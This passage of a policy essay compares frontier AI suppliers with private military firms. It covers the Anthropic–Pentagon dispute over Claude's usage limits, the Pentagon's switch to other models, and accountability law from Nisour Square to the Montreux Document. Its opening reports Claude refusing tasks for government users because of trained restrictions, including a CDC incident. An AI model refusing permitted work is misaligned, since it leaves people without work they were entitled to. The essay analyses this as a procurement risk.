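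Refusals that come from training are a more realistic danger. Katsas noted that restrictions inside Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. One such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the commercial version of Claude rather than the one made for national security customers, and Anthropic helped fix it. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it and could keep an old version if it disliked the new one. It couldn't do so for long, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Katsas put it. The Pentagon therefore depends on how a developer trains the next model, and testing is unlikely to reveal every case where that model will refuse.

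This looks like Singer's monitoring problem, except that the client can fail to understand what it has bought even when the supplier hides nothing. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. The Pentagon was just as unable to see inside the models it used after replacing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google.

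A buyer worried about refusals could ask for fewer of them in the contract. OpenAI and the Pentagon have both issued denials about a document with a clause on "minimal refusal rates", so it's weak evidence of what either agreed to. Such a clause would go further than an "any lawful use" term, which governs what users may ask of a model but not whether the model will comply.

### The firm as a restraint on the state

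Unlike Gurkha Security Guards, which broke its contract, Anthropic refused to change the terms it had already agreed. The two limits had been in the Pentagon's usage policy from the start, and they were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon was entitled to want new terms as it found new uses for Claude. But Anthropic did not desert the department by declining them, because Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

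The balance of power also differed greatly. The deserters Singer describes worked for weak governments and faced no real punishment for leaving. Anthropic is an American company subject to its own client's authority, and that client could ban its products, threaten to compel its work and tell other companies to avoid it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. On this view, the state was the stronger party, and the company's terms were a modest check on what the state could do to its own citizens. Singer's principal-agent argument is of little use in assessing such a check, because in it he treats the client's goals as legitimate and asks only whether the firm will serve them.

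The usual objection is that a company that sells a missile doesn't decide where it lands, and that elected governments, not executives, answer to the public for wars. Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that the limits ruled out kinds of use, not targets, and came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail. Similarly, an aircraft maker can set a maximum load for a wing without interfering with the air force's choice of targets.

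This reply works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic is well placed to answer the technical question of whether Claude can reliably identify a combatant, though the Pentagon might decide to take the risk anyway. Whether the law protects Americans well enough from AI surveillance is a political question, and Anthropic has no special authority to settle it. It can still decline to take part, as any company can decline a job. The missile comparison is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's other argument. The Pentagon treats Claude as a finished good, like a missile, when the dispute is over who decides how to use it. But to argue that Claude is dangerous, it points to Anthropic's continuing work on the model, which makes Claude more like a service.

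The dispute also doesn't fit neatly with Singer's picture of a firm putting profit ahead of its client's security. Anthropic gave up military revenue to keep its limits. In his memo, Michael suggested a commercial motive, accusing the company of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Anthropic could have given up that revenue and still had a commercial motive, given how much a lab depends on its civilian customers and staff. Defenders of the 1990s firms assumed that concern for reputation would make a company do what its client wanted, but it may have given Anthropic a reason to refuse.

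Anthropic's refusal was a weak restraint on the state, because OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI stands by the limits in its agreement, while Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater". If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon accepted similar limits from a competitor, which weakens the claim that such limits endanger national security. Amodei's account implies instead that the Pentagon avoided the limits by finding a supplier willing to drop them.

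### Replacing Claude

The move away from Claude gives some idea of how dependent the Pentagon had become on it. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by about the start of September. The department could keep using them until then, and US forces reportedly did so in the Iran campaign after the ban. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in that conflict, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but that phrase doesn't identify the supplier.

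The Pentagon missed Hegseth's original deadline to stop using Claude. On September 11 it was still preparing to move its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, so it roughly met the later target. That was more than a month after the original deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 정 (2026) attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which used the model to sort and analyse intelligence.

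Claude kept working during the seven months engineers took to replace it, and the Pentagon had rival models available. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil by the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Singer feared that an army would break down if even a modest number of its contractors' employees walked out. The Pentagon's orderly exit from Claude doesn't test that fear, because nobody walked out, but it does suggest that a large customer can replace a frontier model in months if competitors sell something comparable.

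The state has less freedom when competitors don't offer a substitute. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Press reports cited in Lin's judgment said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

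## Who answers for harm: the law on military contractors compared with the law on AI suppliers

The Anthropic dispute was about who decides how the military may use a product. Another question is who should answer for the deaths if that use goes wrong and kills civilians. Singer concluded in 2004 that often nobody was held accountable when a military contractor caused the harm.

### Mercenary, military and civilian law

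In *War, Profits, and the Vacuum of Law*, Singer (2004) found that employees of privatized military firms could escape the rules on mercenaries, soldiers and civilians alike.

The main treaty definition of a mercenary, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, has six conditions, and a person must meet all of them. Among other things, a mercenary must take a direct part in the fighting, come from outside the countries at war, and fight essentially for private gain. Trainers and supply staff fall outside the definition because they don't fight, and anyone who does fight can claim to believe in the cause or to want adventure. A government can also avoid the definition by giving contractors an official status, as Papua New Guinea did in 1997 when it made the staff of the British firm Sandline "special constables". A 1989 UN convention kept most of the conditions, but it didn't get the 22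 ratifications it needed until 2001, and by 2004 nobody had been prosecuted under it.

American military law covered soldiers but not the civilians working beside them. In 2000 Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act to let federal courts try such civilians, but at first it covered only the Pentagon's contractors, not the CIA's. Where American law did not apply, prosecution was left to the courts of the country where the crime took place, which were often too weak to act. When employees of the American firm DynCorp faced allegations of statutory rape and abetting prostitution in the Balkans, the company flew them out before anyone could arrest them. It also fired two colleagues who had made the allegations public.

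One of Singer's cases resembles the problem of AI targeting. In 1998, employees of Airscan, an aerial surveillance company, coordinated an airstrike on a Colombian village thought to be a rebel stronghold. The strike killed eighteen unarmed civilians, nine of them children. When a reporter asked whether the US embassy would help Colombia pursue the employees in court, a State Department official replied, "Our job is to protect Americans, not investigate Americans."

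### Getting around the legislature

Singer also used Colombia as an example of how outsourcing weakens democratic control. Congress had limited the size and scope of the US military's role in the country's civil war. Singer (2005) argued in *Outsourcing War* that the Bush administration got around those limits by hiring PMFs. In Iraq, contractors spared the administration from calling up more reservists, and contractor deaths didn't appear on public casualty lists. US export rules also let firms sell military services abroad without notifying Congress if the contract was worth less than $50 million, and firms could easily split larger contracts to stay below that threshold.

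Singer has not extended this argument to AI, and it applies there only in part. Software doesn't count towards a limit on troops, and no grieving family writes to Congress when a drone is lost, but both would be equally true if the government had written the software itself. Buying data is a better parallel. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers. They argue that much of what agencies buy this way may concern Americans and should require a warrant. Here the private purchase is itself the way around the law, as it was in Colombia. AI makes such data more useful because it can search far more of it than human analysts could, which was part of Anthropic's case for its limit on surveillance.

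### Nisour Square

The best-known test of the legal gap began on September 16, 2007, when guards from the American firm Blackwater opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad. UN Geneva's *US pardons Blackwater guards affront justice* (2020) reports that 14 unarmed civilians were killed and at least 17 wounded, though some accounts give 17 dead. The guards said they had come under attack, but American investigators concluded that the shooting was unprovoked.

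The United States would not let Iraqi courts try the men. American prosecutors had a different problem because Blackwater was protecting diplomats for the State Department, not working for the Pentagon. Congress had by then widened the 2000 act to cover other agencies' contractors if their work supported the Pentagon's mission. According to the appeals ruling circulated by the U.S. Department of Justice (2017), the guards met this test because they freed soldiers to concentrate on rebuilding Iraq, though a court could easily have read the mission more narrowly.

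Evidence linked individual guards to specific shots. Witnesses described two distinct pops, after which a car began to roll forward with its driver covered in blood. Nicholas Slatten was the team's best marksman and carried a sniper rifle. Spent magazines lay outside the vehicle another guard had driven. But the appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten because the first jury had not heard a colleague's statement that he himself had fired the first shots. The court also struck down the other three defendants' 30-year sentences as disproportionate for men whose job required them to carry guns in a war zone.

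In 2019, twelve years after the killings, Slatten was sentenced to life in prison and the other three to between twelve and fifteen years. President Trump pardoned all four on December 22, 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Presidential Pardons* notice. The White House cited their military service and a late disclosure that the lead Iraqi investigator may have had ties to insurgents. UN experts called the pardons an affront to justice and said the Geneva Conventions oblige states to hold war criminals accountable even when they are contractors.

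The case weakens Singer's claim of a legal vacuum, since Congress filled part of the gap and a jury convicted the contractors. But the pardons show that such laws achieve little if the government that hired the contractors later excuses them.

### The Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct

Two international documents on private military and security companies (PMSCs) followed within about three years of the shooting. PMSC is the usual term in international law for roughly the firms Singer called PMFs.

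Seventeen states agreed on *The Montreux Document* in 2008, after an initiative by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which published it in 2009. The document is addressed to governments. It restates their existing duties under human rights law and international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and lists good practices for choosing and supervising contractors. A state that hires a private military and security company (PMSC) keeps its own legal obligations. It is also responsible for the company's violations in certain circumstances, for example if it instructed the staff, effectively controlled them or formally gave them governmental powers.

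The Montreux Document now has the support of 61 states and three international organisations, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's (FDFA) page *The Montreux Document*. It is not binding, and its forum for participating states exists only for informal exchange. However, it defines a private military and security company (PMSC) broadly, as any business that provides military services, "irrespective of how they describe themselves", including maintaining and operating weapons systems. Anduril's maintenance work would probably qualify under that definition.

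The second document, the *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (International Code of Conduct Association, 2021), is addressed to companies. It amends a 2010 text and allows guards to use firearms only in self-defence, in defence of others, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that threatens life. Companies must also vet and train their staff, report incidents and handle complaints. The Code creates no legal obligations of its own. The Association, which oversees it, certifies and monitors companies and can expel them, but it can't compel anyone to hand over evidence. It has received 57 complaints since it began work, 19 of which alleged a breach of the Code. That is few for an industry that operates in war zones, where many victims have probably never heard of the Association.

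Singer warned in 2004 that voluntary codes let firms claim good conduct without any real commitment to punishing breaches. ICoCA does have some influence where clients insist on membership. According to ICoCA's *Q1* (2026), the minutes of an April board meeting, it now includes 189 companies and ten governments, up from three governments in 2017. It attributes much of its growth to clients that require certification in their tenders, especially in Iraq and Somalia. This method depends on buyers who want restraint, but the Pentagon, the dominant buyer of American military AI, has been using its contracts to remove suppliers' restrictions.

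### From rules for guards to rules for design

The Code's definition of security services already includes intelligence, surveillance and support for armed forces, so Mouratidi thinks it arguably covers companies that supply military AI. But most of its detailed rules concern guns, detention and the conduct of guards. In *AI Broke the Code* (2025), Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, argues that the Code is still written as if the danger comes from armed people on the ground. He uses Anduril as his main example of a firm whose products move between commercial, police and military customers and fit the Code badly.

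Lubin's main proposal is to regulate design. The Code tells companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights or IHL, but developers make thousands of choices about data, software and what the operator sees before anyone uses an AI system. Lubin wants obligations to begin with those choices. The Code also bars goods "derived from" violations, and Lubin suggests that this could already justify making a company delete a model trained on unlawfully gathered data. ICoCA's *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age* (2025) accepts that security technology can help select targets and proposes using the Code to develop standards for it.

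Lubin is right that the important decisions often come early, but auditing them would be hard. An inspector can check whether a guard has completed weapons training, but judging whether engineers chose suitable training images requires technical skill and, for military systems, access to secrets. Lubin also wants to define security services by their effects, which risks covering too much. South Africa's 1997 law on foreign military assistance used a broad definition, and the law's sponsor later admitted that it would apply to universities and aid workers.

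Mouratidi compares AI suppliers with PMSCs and weapons makers and reaches a similar view of design. No treaty directly binds AI suppliers or PMSCs, and both work under rules that bind their client states. Mouratidi finds two legally important differences. First, design decisions matter more in machine learning than in older weapons, because the system draws its rules from data. Second, suppliers continually update military AI, which makes it resemble a service. They have to do this because most current military models are "frozen", meaning they don't learn during use. Some states would like to do this work themselves but lack the experts.

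### When an engineer becomes a lawful target

Civilians in a war are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A guard who joins an assault is clearly taking a direct part. On a narrow reading, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it causes harm in a single causal step or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation.

An engineer who builds a model in California in peacetime falls far short of this threshold. Mouratidi thinks only forward-deployed engineers could plausibly meet it, and even for them ordinary maintenance may not be enough. Restoring a crashed server at a headquarters is probably too remote from any particular attack, but adjusting the software during an operation so that it can find a particular convoy, which aircraft then strike, looks much more like part of the attack.

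Experts disagree about cases in between. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts couldn't agree whether a civilian participates directly in hostilities by supplying malware if they know it will be used in attacks but don't know the targets. An engineer who tunes a targeting model is often in much the same position.

This test determines whom an enemy may attack, not who is to blame for a civilian's death. An engineer who has made a disastrous error can still be fully protected from attack. The engineer's workplace can nonetheless be a lawful target if it contributes to military action, even with civilians inside. Mouratidi cites Iran's recent attacks on Amazon's data centres, seemingly prompted by the company's part in US and Israeli targeting.

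### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to check whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Lawyers reviewing a conventional bomb can study its design and test results and reach a conclusion that should hold for years.

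Mouratidi says these reviews cover both autonomous weapons and software that helps people choose targets. Lubin is more doubtful that they can keep up with software that has both civilian and military uses. A general-purpose language model is not obviously a weapon when the Pentagon buys it, and it may become part of one only when a user connects it to targeting data. Retraining can also make a review out of date, for example by changing which objects a system recognises as tanks, but a new review after every small update would be impractical. A sensible rule would require a new review whenever a change could affect what the system strikes.

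The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use. In 2019, seven years after issuing the first version, the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had needed this review. Officials can waive the review for "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define, though since 2025 the Pentagon has had to report waivers to Congress. Toh and Ayoub also point out that the directive doesn't specify who is accountable if an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm.

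### From the trigger to the training data

In Baghdad, prosecutors could trace a death to the man who fired the bullet. Harm from an AI-generated target list is harder to trace because more people contribute to it. One engineer chooses the training images, and another decides how confident the model must be before it flags an object. A second company may combine the model's output with other data. An analyst accepts the result, a commander approves the strike, and a pilot carries it out. The target may be a family's house even if all of them do their jobs competently.

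Criminal courts generally convict only people who intended the harm or knew it was likely, and a statistical error may involve no such person. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time in good conditions and 30% in snow, while soldiers managed 84%. Today's models may do much better. But a developer who knows that a system will sometimes be wrong still doesn't know which strike will go wrong, and the client decides whether to rely on the system in snow.

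Investigators can sometimes trace the fault. In 2021 the US Air Force found that a target recognition system detected missile threats correctly only 25% of the time, because the test footage came from a different angle than the training footage. When drone boats failed in a Navy exercise off California, the cause was a problem combining software from Anduril and another contractor, which Anduril said it later fixed. In both cases testers could examine the system in controlled conditions. After a real strike, investigators would need records of the model's version, its output and what the operator did with that output.

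### Who checks the systems

Singer complained in 2005 that the public couldn't use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain military firms' contracts. The Intercept obtained AI contracts by suing under that act, but with large gaps. The government blacked out everything under the heading "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, so readers can't tell how strict the controls are. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks.

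Suppliers may know little about what happens after delivery. Amodei said he didn't know whether Anthropic's tools played a part in the strike on Iranian schoolchildren, which is plausible because the company can't see into classified networks. The Intercept's reporting doesn't establish that any company's AI contributed to the strike. Keeping suppliers out of these networks protects military secrets, but it also means that an AI developer can't investigate a failure unless the Pentagon reports it, whereas Blackwater's managers could at least question their guards.

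The Pentagon therefore has to do much of the checking, and it has cut the staff who do it. Hegseth halved the number of employees in the office that oversees testing of major weapons, which covers 268 systems, and ended its contractor support. The administration has also curtailed the department's work on reducing civilian harm. Hegseth wants faster procurement because he says the Pentagon acquires new weapons too slowly for the threats it faces, and delay does have drawbacks. But the department was short of capacity even before the cuts. In 2022 its innovation unit found that it lacked the people and tools to check whether AI vendors followed its ethical principles, and that it was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Singer described a similar arrangement after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, where the only formal inquiry into a contractor's corporate responsibility was conducted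 by the contractor itself, CACI.

### State responsibility and product rules

A good reply to the demand for new rules on AI suppliers is that the state already answers for what its forces do. To hold a state responsible for a private guard's actions, a victim must show a link between the two, such as state instructions or effective control. A soldier who fires on a computer's recommendation is an agent of the state, so the victim doesn't have to prove that link. In this respect the law is clearer for AI than for PMSCs. AI suppliers should therefore face the kind of rules that apply to weapons makers, such as testing, legal review and export controls, and a code written for armed guards would be of little use.

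This argument is persuasive for Anduril's missiles and for most uses of a language model. It is less persuasive for victims, because a state can be responsible under international law without paying anyone. Toh and Ayoub note that civilians harmed by US military action depend on an ad hoc system of compensation. Product rules also assume a finished product, whereas AI's data, algorithms and models come from many companies and countries, which makes export controls hard to apply. No product test covers an engineer who works beside the client's analysts during an operation, so rules on contractors' staff still have some use.

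National regulation should be easier for AI firms than it was for the companies Singer studied. He doubted it could work for those companies because they had few assets and could move or change their names. When South Africa began to regulate Executive Outcomes, the company's founder said three other African countries had offered it a home. A frontier lab that depends on American data centres, investors and customers can't leave so easily. The United States can require testing and record-keeping from its AI suppliers, so the remaining gaps are largely a political choice.

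### Functions that states should not outsource

The Montreux Document and the Code both assume that states will outsource, but a UN working group has been drafting an instrument that would prohibit some outsourcing. According to Lubin, the March 2025 draft would bar states from contracting out combat, detention and interrogation. Earlier versions also listed intelligence collection, police powers and the transfer of military knowledge.

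The narrower list would do little about AI suppliers, because a company whose software ranks targets could say that soldiers still do the fighting. The earlier ban on outsourcing intelligence collection might have covered some of Palantir's work, but it would also have covered many services that states have bought from contractors for decades, making agreement harder.

The instrument was still a draft when the working group met to discuss it in April 2025. Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework* (2025) reports that the group had held five earlier sessions since 2019 and that its latest mandate ran until October 2026.
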